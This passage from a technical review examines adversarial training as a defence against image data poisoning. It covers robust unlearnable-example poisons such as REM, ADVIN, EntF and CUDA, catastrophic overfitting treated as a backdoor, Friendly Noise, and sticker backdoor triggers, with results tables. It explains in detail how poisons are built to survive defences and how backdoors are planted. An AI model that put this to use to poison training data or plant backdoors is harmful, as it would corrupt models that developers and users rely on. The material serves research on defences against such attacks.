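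On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models can now classify clean pictures nearly as accurately as ordinarily trained ones, even at 8/255. The top model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, while a smaller, ordinarily trained network on the same list gets 94.78% of clean pictures right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the top model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, along with the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which relate robustness to model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic pictures. They trained the model on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. Such gains may be partly illusory. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that training on a small fraction of the synthetic pictures, such as the 1% most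 similar to the test pictures, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

Larger networks need more data to justify their extra compute. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, moving from a large ViT to a huge one took more than three times the compute and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. With a longer training schedule and ImageNet-21K, a collection of 13 million images, the same move raised it by 2.2 points. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a related pattern in language models, where larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust but still took more total compute to train.

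This dependence on extra data is a problem for a developer whose own data is poisoned. A developer with a billion clean photographs would have little need for the poisoned ones, and an image generator trained on poisoned pictures might reproduce the poison. Adversarial training on ImageNet alone is therefore the better guide, and in these experiments it reached 73% to 79% clean accuracy at 4/255. If the poison did as little extra damage as it does on CIFAR-10, that would be an excellent result against the 4/255 version of ImageNet-P, which reduces an undefended ResNet-18 to 3.57% accuracy. It would also contradict the earlier comparison, in which ordinary training on a clean tenth of ImageNet did about as well as adversarial training on all of it.

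### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The obvious way to save compute is to reduce $K$ to one. The attack starts from a random change to the image and moves every pixel value once, by a large step, so training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. Another method uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights, updates both at once, and repeats this several times on the same batch.

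Both shortcuts can come close to the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' seven-step model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists 44.04% for that model, 43.21% for a one-step method from 2020 and 41.47% for a gradient-reusing method from 2019, though the networks differ. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) points out that large runs now depend on weak attacks of this kind.

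But training against weak attacks can fail in a peculiar way. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which applied adversarial training to ImageNet, reported an early form of this failure. The adversarially trained models sometimes did better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect the paper called "label leaking". The attack used the true label to calculate how to change each image, and the models had learnt to exploit regularities in those changes.

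In its severe form, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the model resists only the weak attack it was trained on and fails against stronger ones. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with a large perturbation budget of 16/255, that collapsed this way in the 13th epoch. At the end of training, the model classified 76.62% of pictures correctly after a one-step attack and 0.00% after a ten-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 80.80%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy and the one-step attack would have missed the failure.

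Zhao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model has in effect acquired a backdoor. The one-step changes to all images in a class come to share a faint pattern, and the model learns to predict the label from that pattern. To test this, they averaged the changes for each class during training and added a penalty that discouraged individual changes from resembling the average. With the penalty, the model did not collapse, and the final version classified 33.99% of images correctly under the ten-step attack. Other researchers' fine-tuning methods for removing backdoors also repaired collapsed models in most cases, though the collapse tended to return when one-step training resumed.

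An availability poison adds the same kind of pattern to the training data from outside, so Zhao and colleagues tested one of their remedies for the collapse on poisoned data. The remedy penalizes weights whose size is far from typical for their layer, and it needs no attack steps. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one error-minimizing pattern per class and measured accuracy on clean images at three attack budgets.

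| Training method | Time | Budget 8/255 | Budget 6/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.4 minutes | 9.85% | 10.05% | 17.50% |
| Weight penalty | 15.5 minutes | 46.57% | 86.48% | 86.71% |
| Adversarial training | 36.8 minutes | 86.32% | 86.89% | 86.95% |

The penalty worked as well as adversarial training up to 6/255 and took almost no extra time, but it lost most of its benefit at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a stronger pattern is so easy to connect with the label that the network doesn't need abnormal weights to do it. That is plausible, but it weakens the analogy, because the most heavily poisoned models then lack the abnormal weights that mark a collapsed model.

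The adversarial training in this table took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, which corresponds to one or two attack steps according to the formula. If that is right, adversarial training can defeat a class-wide poison at the usual budget even with so few attack steps.

But a collapse would probably be much more harmful on poisoned data than on clean data. Tao and colleagues' theorem caps the clean loss at the worst-case loss on the poisoned pictures. A collapsed model has a low loss under the one-step attack but an enormous worst-case loss, so the cap is too high to be useful, and nothing stops the model from going back to the poisoner's pattern. A developer could detect the collapse without any clean pictures by running a ten-step attack on a few hundred held-out poisoned pictures after each epoch. This check would take little compute, and a collapse would appear as a sudden drop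 in robust accuracy.

The danger may also be smaller at the perturbation budgets common on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues used a single attack step in both stages at 4/255, their small ViT had 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 52.5% when the second stage used three steps. But Wu and colleagues observed oscillating losses that led to overfitting in their ImageNet runs, so size alone does not make the training stable.

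### Defences without a worst-case search

Some rival defences process the pictures before training. Image Shortcut Squeezing, from 2023, uses greyscale conversion, JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of brightness levels. If only eight levels remain, for example, each covers 32 pixel values. Raising a value from 120 to 126 then changes nothing, because both belong to the level from 96 to 127. Such processing needs no gradients, so it adds negligible computation. A poisoner can prepare for it, however. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, point out that the list of operations is short, so the owner of the data can easily build the same operations into the making of the poison.

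Another group of defences relies on augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training. UEraser, also from 2023, distorts each picture in several random ways, using effects such as warped patterns and shuffled colour channels, and in the early epochs trains on whichever version has the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it picks the worst of a few random changes instead of following a gradient, and the changes can be far larger than 8/255.

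Dang and colleagues ran UEraser on six CIFAR-10 poisons. Published tests of adversarial training cover four of them, with the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, and the same attack budget of 8/255. The table's adversarial training figures come from Zhu and colleagues, except for the generator noise, which Tao and colleagues tested in 2021.

| Training data | Adversarial training | UEraser |
|---|---|---|
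| Clean | 85.10% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 84.57% | 83.88% |
| Adversarial poison (the method behind ImageNet-P) | 82.70% | 88.39% |
| NTGA | 84.22% | 90.21% |
| Noise from a trained generator | 82.84% | 89.66% |

UEraser beats adversarial training by about six points or more on three of the poisons and does slightly worse on error-minimizing noise. The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training, which reached 88.14% on the adversarial poison with a smaller defence budget of 4/255, but UEraser doesn't require users to guess a budget.

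According to Dang and colleagues, UEraser lengthens training on CIFAR-10 from 30 epochs to 200, before counting the extra versions of each picture. Thirty epochs of seven-step adversarial training would take 30 × 8, or 240 epochs' worth of passes, so UEraser saves little computation if 30 epochs are enough for adversarial training.

Dang and colleagues tried replacing UEraser's random choice of distortions with a gradient search over up to 18 kinds. They searched for distortions that raised the loss of a network already trained on poisoned pictures. Distortions found using pictures with error-minimizing noise gave 80.0% accuracy on that poison but only 22.10% on autoregressive perturbations, where UEraser got 89.36%. The researchers argue that a poisoner would find their method hard to anticipate, but they did not test an adaptive attack.

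The effect of adding plain random noise to training images depends greatly on the poison. Zhao and colleagues used it to raise accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22% on images that had each been poisoned with a separate error-minimizing change. In the 2021 tests by Tao and colleagues, random noise made almost no difference against five of the six poisons.

### Friendly Noise and targeted poisons

Random noise is more useful against targeted poisons made by gradient matching, because the attacker has to tune each poisoned picture very finely. Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper on Friendly Noise combines random noise with noise fitted to each picture. After five epochs of training, the defender searches for the largest change to each picture, within 16/255, that barely changes the network's output. For the rest of training, the defender adds this fixed change to the picture, plus fresh random noise each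 time the picture is used.

Friendly Noise needs fewer passes than adversarial training because it searches only once. With $E$ epochs and $K$ attack steps, adversarial training takes $E(K+1)$ passes per picture. Friendly Noise takes $E + T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in its search. Liu and colleagues used 80 epochs and 20 steps, for a total of 100 passes, compared with 640 for seven-step adversarial training.

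One comparison of defences used 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and an attack budget of 16/255. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75% of the time and clean accuracy was 93.50%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated poisons | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 92.03% | 2 h 37 min |
| Dropping isolated examples | 0% | 90.04% | 48 min |
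| Friendly Noise with random noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |

Adversarial training looks ineffective in Liu and colleagues' test, although it stopped nearly all poisons in Geiping and colleagues' test with last-layer retraining. The clean accuracy of 92.03% suggests that Liu and colleagues used a small defence budget, since a budget of 8/255 usually lowers a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to about 85%. A larger budget would presumably have stopped more poisons but reduced accuracy further. Friendly Noise avoids that trade-off and takes a quarter of the time.

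The more elaborate half of the method may not be necessary. In a separate test, uniform random noise alone, at twice the usual strength, also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and left clean accuracy at 91.61%. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish the effect of noise alone from that of the full method.

Liu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would face an impossible task, because random noise that moves each of $p$ pixels up or down has $2^p$ possible patterns. But the attacker could average over a sample of these patterns, as poisoners already do with random crops and flips. Liu and colleagues tried this with Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack. Its success rate against the defence rose from 21.52% to 31.05% when the attacker prepared for the random noise, and to 30.50% when the attacker prepared for both kinds of noise. They conclude that the adaptation failed, because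 the differences lie within the margin of error. However, the margins are eight or nine percentage points, so the results are equally compatible with a modest success.

Starting from a pretrained network takes even less compute, because most of the training has already been done. It can protect against poisons aimed at an older model, as MagFace did against one version of Fawkes, but it can also give an attacker a known network to target. When Liu and colleagues kept such a network fixed and retrained only the last layer, their defence cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 35%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 92.13% to 79.35%, a much worse trade-off than in training from scratch.

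### Does cost explain the missing tests?

The defences that need less compute give developers a good reason not to use adversarial training, at least against the poisons in these tables. But most of them did not exist in 2021, so they cannot explain why nobody scaled up adversarial training then. They also have not been tested on larger datasets. Friendly Noise needs 37 minutes on CIFAR-10, yet Liu and colleagues tested it on no other dataset, and Dang and colleagues leave ImageNet to future work. If compute were the main obstacle, these defences should have been tested on ImageNet long before adversarial training was.

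Compute matters to a small research group. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* estimates that a single set of design comparisons on the full ImageNet would take 2,632 hours on Google's TPUv3 chips. But by the field's standards, the missing test of adversarial training on ImageNet-P would take little compute. Wang and colleagues' smallest ImageNet run, with a ViT of under 100 million weights, took about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, less than 1% of what they used for ViT-g/14. Someone could repeat that run on the poisoned photographs and use the published 73.0% as the clean result for comparison. Shrinking the photographs to 112 pixels would blur the poison and might weaken it, so the test would also need an ordinary training run on shrunken poisoned photographs.

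Even the much longer test of simulated poisons looks feasible by this measure. With ten targets, it would take about as long as 160 ordinary ImageNet runs. A ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion operations for a forward pass, so 100 epochs on ImageNet take about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, counted in the same way as above. If compute grows in proportion to time, 160 such runs take $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, fewer than the single adversarial run of ConvNeXt-L in 2023.

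## Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

The availability poisons that adversarial training defeated on CIFAR-10 were designed for ordinary training. Since 2021, researchers have also designed poisons to survive adversarial training. Some of these lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models by tens of percentage points, but usually with an attack budget two to four times the defence budget. Some of the reported drops also include accuracy that adversarial training loses even on clean data.

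### Robust error-minimizing noise

Error-minimizing noise changes each picture so that a network's loss on it is close to zero. The network then learns little from the picture because training has almost no error to correct. Adversarial training counters this noise by searching for the change to each picture that raises the loss most, which brings the loss back up.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* presents a version of the noise, known as REM, that takes this search into account. The poisoner trains a network to make the noise by solving

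$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon_a} \; \max_{\|\delta'_i\|\le \varepsilon_d} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_a$ is the attack budget and $\varepsilon_d$ is the poisoner's guess at the defence budget. The innermost search plays the defender and looks for the change $\delta'_i$ that raises the loss most. The middle search looks for noise $\delta_i$ that keeps the loss low even after that change. The outer step updates the noise-making network on the result.

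This only works if the attack budget is larger than the defence budget. If it is not, the defender's search can choose $\delta' = -\delta$, which removes the noise and restores the clean picture. Therefore, for every $\delta$ the poisoner might choose,

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|\le \varepsilon_d} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+\delta'),y\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \qquad \text{when } \varepsilon_a \le \varepsilon_d$$

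and no noise can push the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean picture. The paper derives this inequality and recommends an attack budget larger than the defence budget.

The main tests therefore use an attack budget of 8/255 and defence budgets of up to 4/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test pictures. The REM noise in the table is designed for a defence budget of 4/255.

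| Training data | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, error-minimizing noise | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 88.62% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial poison | 22.51% | 92.16% | 90.53% | 88.02% |
| CIFAR-10, REM | 27.09% | 28.21% | 30.69% | 48.16% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, clean | 80.66% | 76.20% | 72.52% | 66.62% |
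| 100 ImageNet classes, error-minimizing noise | 1.26% | 74.88% | 71.74% | 63.40% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial poison | 9.10% | 75.14% | 70.56% | 63.56% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, REM | 13.74% | 21.58% | 29.40% | 41.66% |

With a defence budget of 4/255, REM lowers accuracy by 41 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on the ImageNet subset, compared with adversarial training on clean data. With the same attack budget as REM, the older poisons lowered accuracy by no more than about three points, so most of REM's effect comes from its design rather than from the larger attack budget.

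In the ImageNet rows, the defence also does very well against the older poisons, on about 130,000 full-sized photographs. A defence budget of 1/255, an eighth of the attack budget, gave about 75% accuracy, within six points of ordinary training on clean photographs. The adversarial poison uses the same method as ImageNet-P, whose makers predicted that adversarial training would lose too much accuracy. That prediction looks too pessimistic for 100 classes. However, the copies of the older poisons in these tests may have been weak. On CIFAR-10, a defence budget of 2/255 gave 90.53% accuracy on the adversarial poison here, but only 22.48% in the later test by Zhu and colleagues.

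REM works only if the poisoner anticipates several of the developer's choices. When the poisoner prepared for a defence budget of 2/255 and the developer used 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.14% instead of 48.16%. When the poisoner did not prepare for the random crops and flips that developers routinely use, accuracy was 89.41%, about what it would be without poison. The choice of network matters too, since a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% when trained on the poisoned pictures and 83.27% when trained on clean ones.

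A developer can also blur the pictures before adversarial training. With an attack budget of 16/255 and a defence budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on pictures poisoned with REM reached 36.37% accuracy. Replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it raised accuracy to 68.70%, not far below the 74.74% for clean pictures blurred in the same way.

The simplest remedy is a larger defence budget. When it equals the attack budget, the REM poison does little or no harm to clean accuracy. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) tested REM with an attack budget of 8/255. Raising the defence budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased accuracy from 48.16% to 78.71%, about six points below the 84.79% that *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports for clean data at that defence budget. Tao and colleagues (2022) measured 85.63% on REM with both budgets at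 8/255, higher than the 82.17% they measured for clean data.

### A poison too large to match

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* presents a poison, ADVIN, with an attack budget of 32/255, much larger than the usual 8/255. A pixel value of 120 can become anything from 88 to 152. According to the paper, people can still recognize the pictures, but the changes are much easier to see than at 8/255.

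ADVIN pushes each class towards the next one on the list. ImageNet-P also pushes each class towards another, but chooses the target class by a different rule. Unlike ImageNet-P, ADVIN uses an adversarially trained network to add robust features of the wrong class, because an ordinary network mostly supplies non-robust features, which adversarial training discards.

They found that a fixed rule for choosing the wrong class was essential. Using a random wrong class, the least likely class or the most easily confused class did not harm adversarial training. With a fixed rule, every cat picture gains features of the same wrong class, and the victim model can learn to use them as a sign of "cat".

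In the last step, the researchers use adversarial training to train the guiding network on the poisoned pictures with the wrong labels, then update the poison. They repeat this until the network assigns 99% of the poisoned pictures to the wrong class. This brings the poison closer to what a new victim network would learn from it.

With a defence budget of 8/255, ADVIN lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.14% to 56.52%. Accuracy on test images altered by an attacker fell from 51.71% to 0.57%. But accuracy on attacked *training* images was over 95%, compared with about 70% for clean training data. A developer could treat this unusually high figure as a warning sign, even without a clean test set.

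The paper's appendix shows what happens to clean accuracy as the defence budget grows:

| Training data | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.62% | 90.17% | 85.14% | 67.94% | 34.50% |
| ADVIN, attack budget 32/255 | 18.05% | 22.16% | 56.52% | 67.36% | 32.53% |

When the developer trains against perturbations of 16/255, half the attack budget, the poison lowers accuracy by less than one point. But the defence itself reduces accuracy to about 68% at that setting, and at the full 32/255 it leaves a nearly useless model. So the developer can neutralize ADVIN but can't get accuracy back to 85%. A poisoner who can make large changes therefore doesn't need to defeat a defence of the same size, because using that defence would make the model too inaccurate.

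### Entangled features at equal budgets

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a case that is harder for the attacker, with both budgets at 8/255. Its poison, EntF, makes the classes look alike to the network instead of adding an easily learned false signal.

The poisoner first trains a reference network and records the features it computes for every training picture. Averaging these over each class $y$ gives a centre $\mu_y$. Li and colleagues describe two ways of using the centres. If $g(x)$ stands for the features of picture $x$, the "push" version moves each picture away from the centre of its own class, and the "pull" version moves it towards the centre of the nearest other class, $y'$:

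$$\text{push: } \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_a} \|g(x+\delta)-\mu_y\| \qquad\qquad \text{pull: } \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_a} \|g(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|$$

A cat picture and a dog picture might both end up with features halfway between cats and dogs. The labels remain correct, but the features no longer separate the two classes clearly.

On CIFAR-10, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained model by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues calculate that this is seven times the drop from earlier poisons and about as harmful as discarding 83% of the training data. Experiments by Tao and colleagues in 2022 support the second comparison. Adversarial training gave them 82.17% accuracy on all of CIFAR-10, 70.99% on a fifth of it and 63.90% on a tenth. A drop of 13.31 points from 82.17% would leave 68.86%, about what those figures suggest for training on the remaining 17% of the data.

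EntF is therefore the best evidence that a matching defence budget does not make a poison harmless. But Zhu and colleagues class it as ineffective against ordinary training, a weakness that REM and ADVIN don't share. A developer with a clean test set who trains in the ordinary way first would see good accuracy and have no reason to use adversarial training. EntF mainly harms developers who use adversarial training as a precaution, or who need it for protection against altered test inputs. Wen and colleagues also show that a hybrid attack can poison both ordinary and adversarial training.

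### Why the theorem still holds

These results are consistent with the 2021 theorem that worst-case loss on the poisoned data limits the loss on clean data. The theorem applies only when the defence budget is at least as large as the attack budget. In the main REM and ADVIN tests, the defence budget was smaller, so the clean image could lie outside the region the defender searched. A ResNet-18 could then have low loss everywhere within 4/255 of a REM image and still misclassify the original, 8/255 away.

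EntF meets the condition, but the theorem only limits clean loss to at most the worst-case loss. If pictures from different classes have similar features, training can't reduce the worst-case loss much, so the limit stays high. Even with no poison, the limit on a typical ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 is about 53%, so EntF can raise the error on unaltered pictures from roughly 15% to 30% without exceeding the limit.

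The REM inequality has the same gap. It rules out noise that makes the worst-case loss lower than the clean loss, so a poisoner whose perturbation budget is no larger than the trainer's can't hide the real image behind an easily learned false signal. But the poisoner can still make the image harder to learn, as EntF does.

### Attacks on robustness

Some developers use adversarial training for its original purpose, to protect the finished model against altered inputs. Tao and colleagues designed what they call a stability attack to make these developers' models vulnerable to such inputs at test time. The attack can leave accuracy on unaltered pictures unchanged or even raise it.

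The attack pushes each picture further towards its own class. The poisoner chooses the changes using a slightly robust network, which is trained adversarially for ten epochs with a budget of only 2/255. With both attack and defence budgets at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned pictures was about six percentage points more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures than one trained on clean data. A developer who checked only this accuracy would think the model had improved, but under the strongest combination of test-time attacks its accuracy was 35.44%, compared with 46.99% after training on clean data.

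The Gaussian example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows why. When the poisoner exaggerated the weak features, adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 produced a classifier that relied on them and was about 92% accurate on clean data. But at test time, an attacker with the same budget can move each weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01, so the weak features cancel out the strong one and accuracy falls to about 49%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be about 84% accurate with or without the attack.

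A defence budget of 0.03 solves the problem in this example, because the search can then bring the exaggerated weak features down from 0.03 to zero. That is one and a half times the attack budget. Tao and colleagues prove more generally that twice the attack budget is always enough to cover every altered test picture the developer wants to protect against. Let $x$ be a clean picture, $x+p$ its poisoned copy and $x+\delta$ an altered version at test time, with $p$ and $\delta$ both within $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality,

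$$\|(x+\delta)-(x+p)\| \;=\; \|\delta-p\| \;\le\; \|\delta\|+\|p\| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon$$

For example, suppose the poisoner raises a pixel from 120 to 128 and a test-time attacker lowers the original value to 112. The two versions differ by 16, twice the budget of 8. Searching within 16 of the poisoned picture covers every picture within 8 of the clean one, so the worst-case loss in the larger region is an upper bound on the loss under a test-time attack. As with the earlier theorem, the bound is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss in the larger region low.

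Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attack budget. Standard adversarial training worked best at 14/255, where accuracy under the strongest attacks rose to 48.63%, slightly higher than with clean training data at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%. The developer has to know the attack budget to choose a good training budget, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable one takes many training runs.

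### Filtering the whole picture

In CUDA, Sadasivan and colleagues give every class its own randomly generated filter and apply it to all pictures of that class, with no limit on how much any pixel can change. On CIFAR-10 the filter is a three-by-three grid of weights, of which one is 1 and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. Each new pixel is the weighted sum of the old pixels under the grid, and the poisoner then rescales the picture so that its brightest value is the maximum allowed.

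The filter changes flat areas very little but can change edges a lot. Suppose the central weight is 1 and the other eight are 0.15. A dark pixel with a value of 20 has five dark neighbours, also at 20, and three white ones at 255. The weighted sum is 20 + 5 × 0.15 × 20 + 3 × 0.15 × 255, or about 150. In a white area the sum is 561. Rescaling reduces the 561 to 255 and the dark pixel's 150 to about 68. The dark pixel's value has risen by 48, six times the usual budget, although the picture only looks somewhat blurred.

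The blur itself does little damage. When Sadasivan and colleagues applied one filter to all the training pictures, ordinary training still gave 90.47% accuracy. When they used a different filter for each class, accuracy fell to 18.48%, because the network learned to recognize the filters. The network classified 99.91% of test pictures correctly when they had their own class's filter, and 2.53% when the researchers swapped the filters between classes.

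The theorem guarantees no protection here unless the defence budget is large enough to cover the changes at the edges. On CIFAR-10 poisoned with CUDA, accuracy after adversarial training fell from 44.40% with a defence budget of 4/255 to 32.85% with 8/255 and 19.32% with 16/255. With REM and ADVIN, a larger budget raised accuracy until the harm from the defence itself outweighed the benefit.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried a defence that searched for the filters that most raised the loss, rather than for small changes to pixels, in the hope of undoing the blur. Accuracy rose to between 38% and 46%, depending on the filter size. This was a reasonable attempt, but they had made the poison themselves, and somebody trying to break CUDA might do better.

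The paper's headline figures for 100 ImageNet classes make the poison look stronger against adversarial training than it is. Accuracy is 40.08% after adversarial training on CUDA and 80.66% after ordinary training on clean photographs, a gap of more than 40 points. But *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 53.12% for adversarial training on clean photographs with the same defence budget of 8/255. Sadasivan and colleagues used that paper's training settings, so the defence probably accounts for about 27 points of the gap and the poison for 13. With a defence budget of 4/255, the poison accounts for more, at 28 points.

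### Newer attacks and their baselines

The baseline is also in question for the 2025 paper on Bayes error, whose poison aims to raise the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. Its 21.5-point drop to 74.5% implies a baseline of 96%, which is typical of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone typically lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy by about five points at 4/255 and nine at 8/255. If the reduction were similar here, the poison would account for about 12 to 17 of the 21.5 points, which is close to EntF's effect and well short of REM's 41 points at unequal budgets.

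Zhu and colleagues based their 2026 poison, MI-UE, on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. They estimated it between the features a network computes from clean pictures and those it computes from poisoned ones, and found that poisons with lower mutual information generally did more harm to ordinary training. The estimate was 0.71 without a poison, 0.63 for REM and 0.50 for MI-UE. After ordinary training, a ResNet-18 had 22.94% accuracy with REM, 14.78% with SEM (a later variant of REM) and 9.95% with MI-UE.

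The poison makes the features of all pictures in a class point in nearly the same direction, while keeping different classes apart. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the features within each class roughly follow a normal distribution, reducing their spread lowers an upper limit on mutual information. A network trained on such pictures can classify them with very little information about what they show.

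Zhu and colleagues report that MI-UE also does more damage than earlier poisons under adversarial training. But mutual information doesn't fully explain why some poisons still work against this defence. EntF has high mutual information, close to that of clean data, yet it considerably harms adversarially trained models. Features from ordinary networks may be the wrong ones to measure, since adversarial training makes a network rely on different features.

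Other recent poisons hide a more complex signal. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) conceals whole meaningful images inside the training pictures. Li and colleagues designed the method to withstand countermeasures that, they say, easily disrupt simpler patterns.

### A little clean data

Nearly all these results are for a poisoner who controls every training picture. Three of the papers also tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the pictures left clean.

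| Poison | Defence budget | All pictures poisoned | One fifth clean | Clean fifth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 4/255 | 48.16% | 88.09% | 79.41% |
| ADVIN | 8/255 | 56.52% | 80.57% | 73.98% |
| CUDA | 4/255 | 44.40% | 84.34% | 79.41% |

In each case, adding the poisoned pictures to the clean fifth raised accuracy by five to nine points. Once the network has enough clean examples to learn real features from, adversarial training can apparently extract useful information even from poisons designed to resist it. But the defence budget still has to be large enough. At 2/255, adding the REM pictures lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.37% to 82.98%.

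The developer may not need the defence in this situation. Sadasivan and colleagues obtained 84.30% from ordinary training on the clean fifth alone. Of the three mixed results in the table, only the one for REM is clearly better.

### Does the cost of these poisons keep the tests small?

REM takes a long time to make because each step of the poisoner's search contains a complete search by the simulated defender. For every batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, the poisoner takes ten steps. Each step tries five random crops and flips, and each of these needs a ten-step attack and one more gradient. That makes 10 × 5 × 11 = 550 gradient passes, followed by 11 more to update the noise-making network. Over 5,000 batches, the total is about six times the number of passes in the victim's adversarial training in the same paper.

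The table combines the times in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* with the times Sadasivan and colleagues give for CUDA. The four older methods ran on one Nvidia V100 processor for CIFAR-10 and on four for ImageNet.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 0.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Adversarial poison | 0.5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| NTGA | 5.2 hours | 14.6 hours |
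| REM | 22.6 hours | 51.2 hours |
| CUDA | 10.8 seconds | 9 minutes |

At REM's rate in the table, poisoning all of ImageNet would take about three weeks on four V100s, which is slow for a small research group but not for a laboratory with many processors. The paper's settings imply about 120 million gradient passes to train the noise-making network for 100 ImageNet classes, roughly as many as a standard 100-epoch run on the full dataset. For the full dataset, training the noise-making network for ten times as long and generating noise for all 1.28 million photographs would take about 1.6 billion passes. Adversarially training ConvNeXt-L on clean ImageNet took about as many passes, each needing nearly 20 times as much computation as a pass through a ResNet-18.

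The other attacks take far less computation. ADVIN needs about five rounds of 60 steps, or 300 gradient passes per picture, not much more than the 250 steps used for ImageNet-P. At the rate in the table, CUDA could filter all of ImageNet in about an hour and a half.

The largest tests of REM and CUDA so far used 100 ImageNet classes. Tao and colleagues went no further than Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, and the ADVIN paper used only datasets of 32-by-32 pictures and about 5,300 face pictures of ten people. The computation needed to make poisons may explain why nobody has tested REM on a larger dataset, but it doesn't explain why nobody has tested CUDA on all of ImageNet, since that would take little more than the adversarial training run itself.

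## Backdoor triggers in image classifiers

Adversarial training works best against poisons that spread a faint change over the whole picture. The classic backdoor trigger is instead a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot. A three-by-three patch covers only 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but it can raise a pixel value from 120 to 255. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 can lower that value only to 247, so the patch stays clearly visible in every version of the picture that the model trains on.

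Attackers often give the patched picture a false label, and adversarial training may then help them. Suppose a picture of a frog has the patch and is labelled "truck". The defender looks for the small change to the picture that makes the model least likely to answer "truck", then trains the model to answer "truck" anyway. The model learns to associate the patch with trucks even when the patch is slightly distorted. Tao and colleagues' theorem does not cover relabelled pictures.

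A developer cannot detect the backdoor from clean accuracy or training loss. The loss on the patched training images is low because the model has learned the patch, so training has no error to correct.

### Evidence that the defence makes backdoors easier to plant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, deliberately used a weak attack. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some pictures of one class and left the labels correct. The aim was to make the trained model assign other pictures with the sticker to that class. They used a defence budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

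| Dataset and network | Sticker | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 3 by 3 pixels | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 3 by 3 pixels | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-50 | 21 by 21 pixels | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

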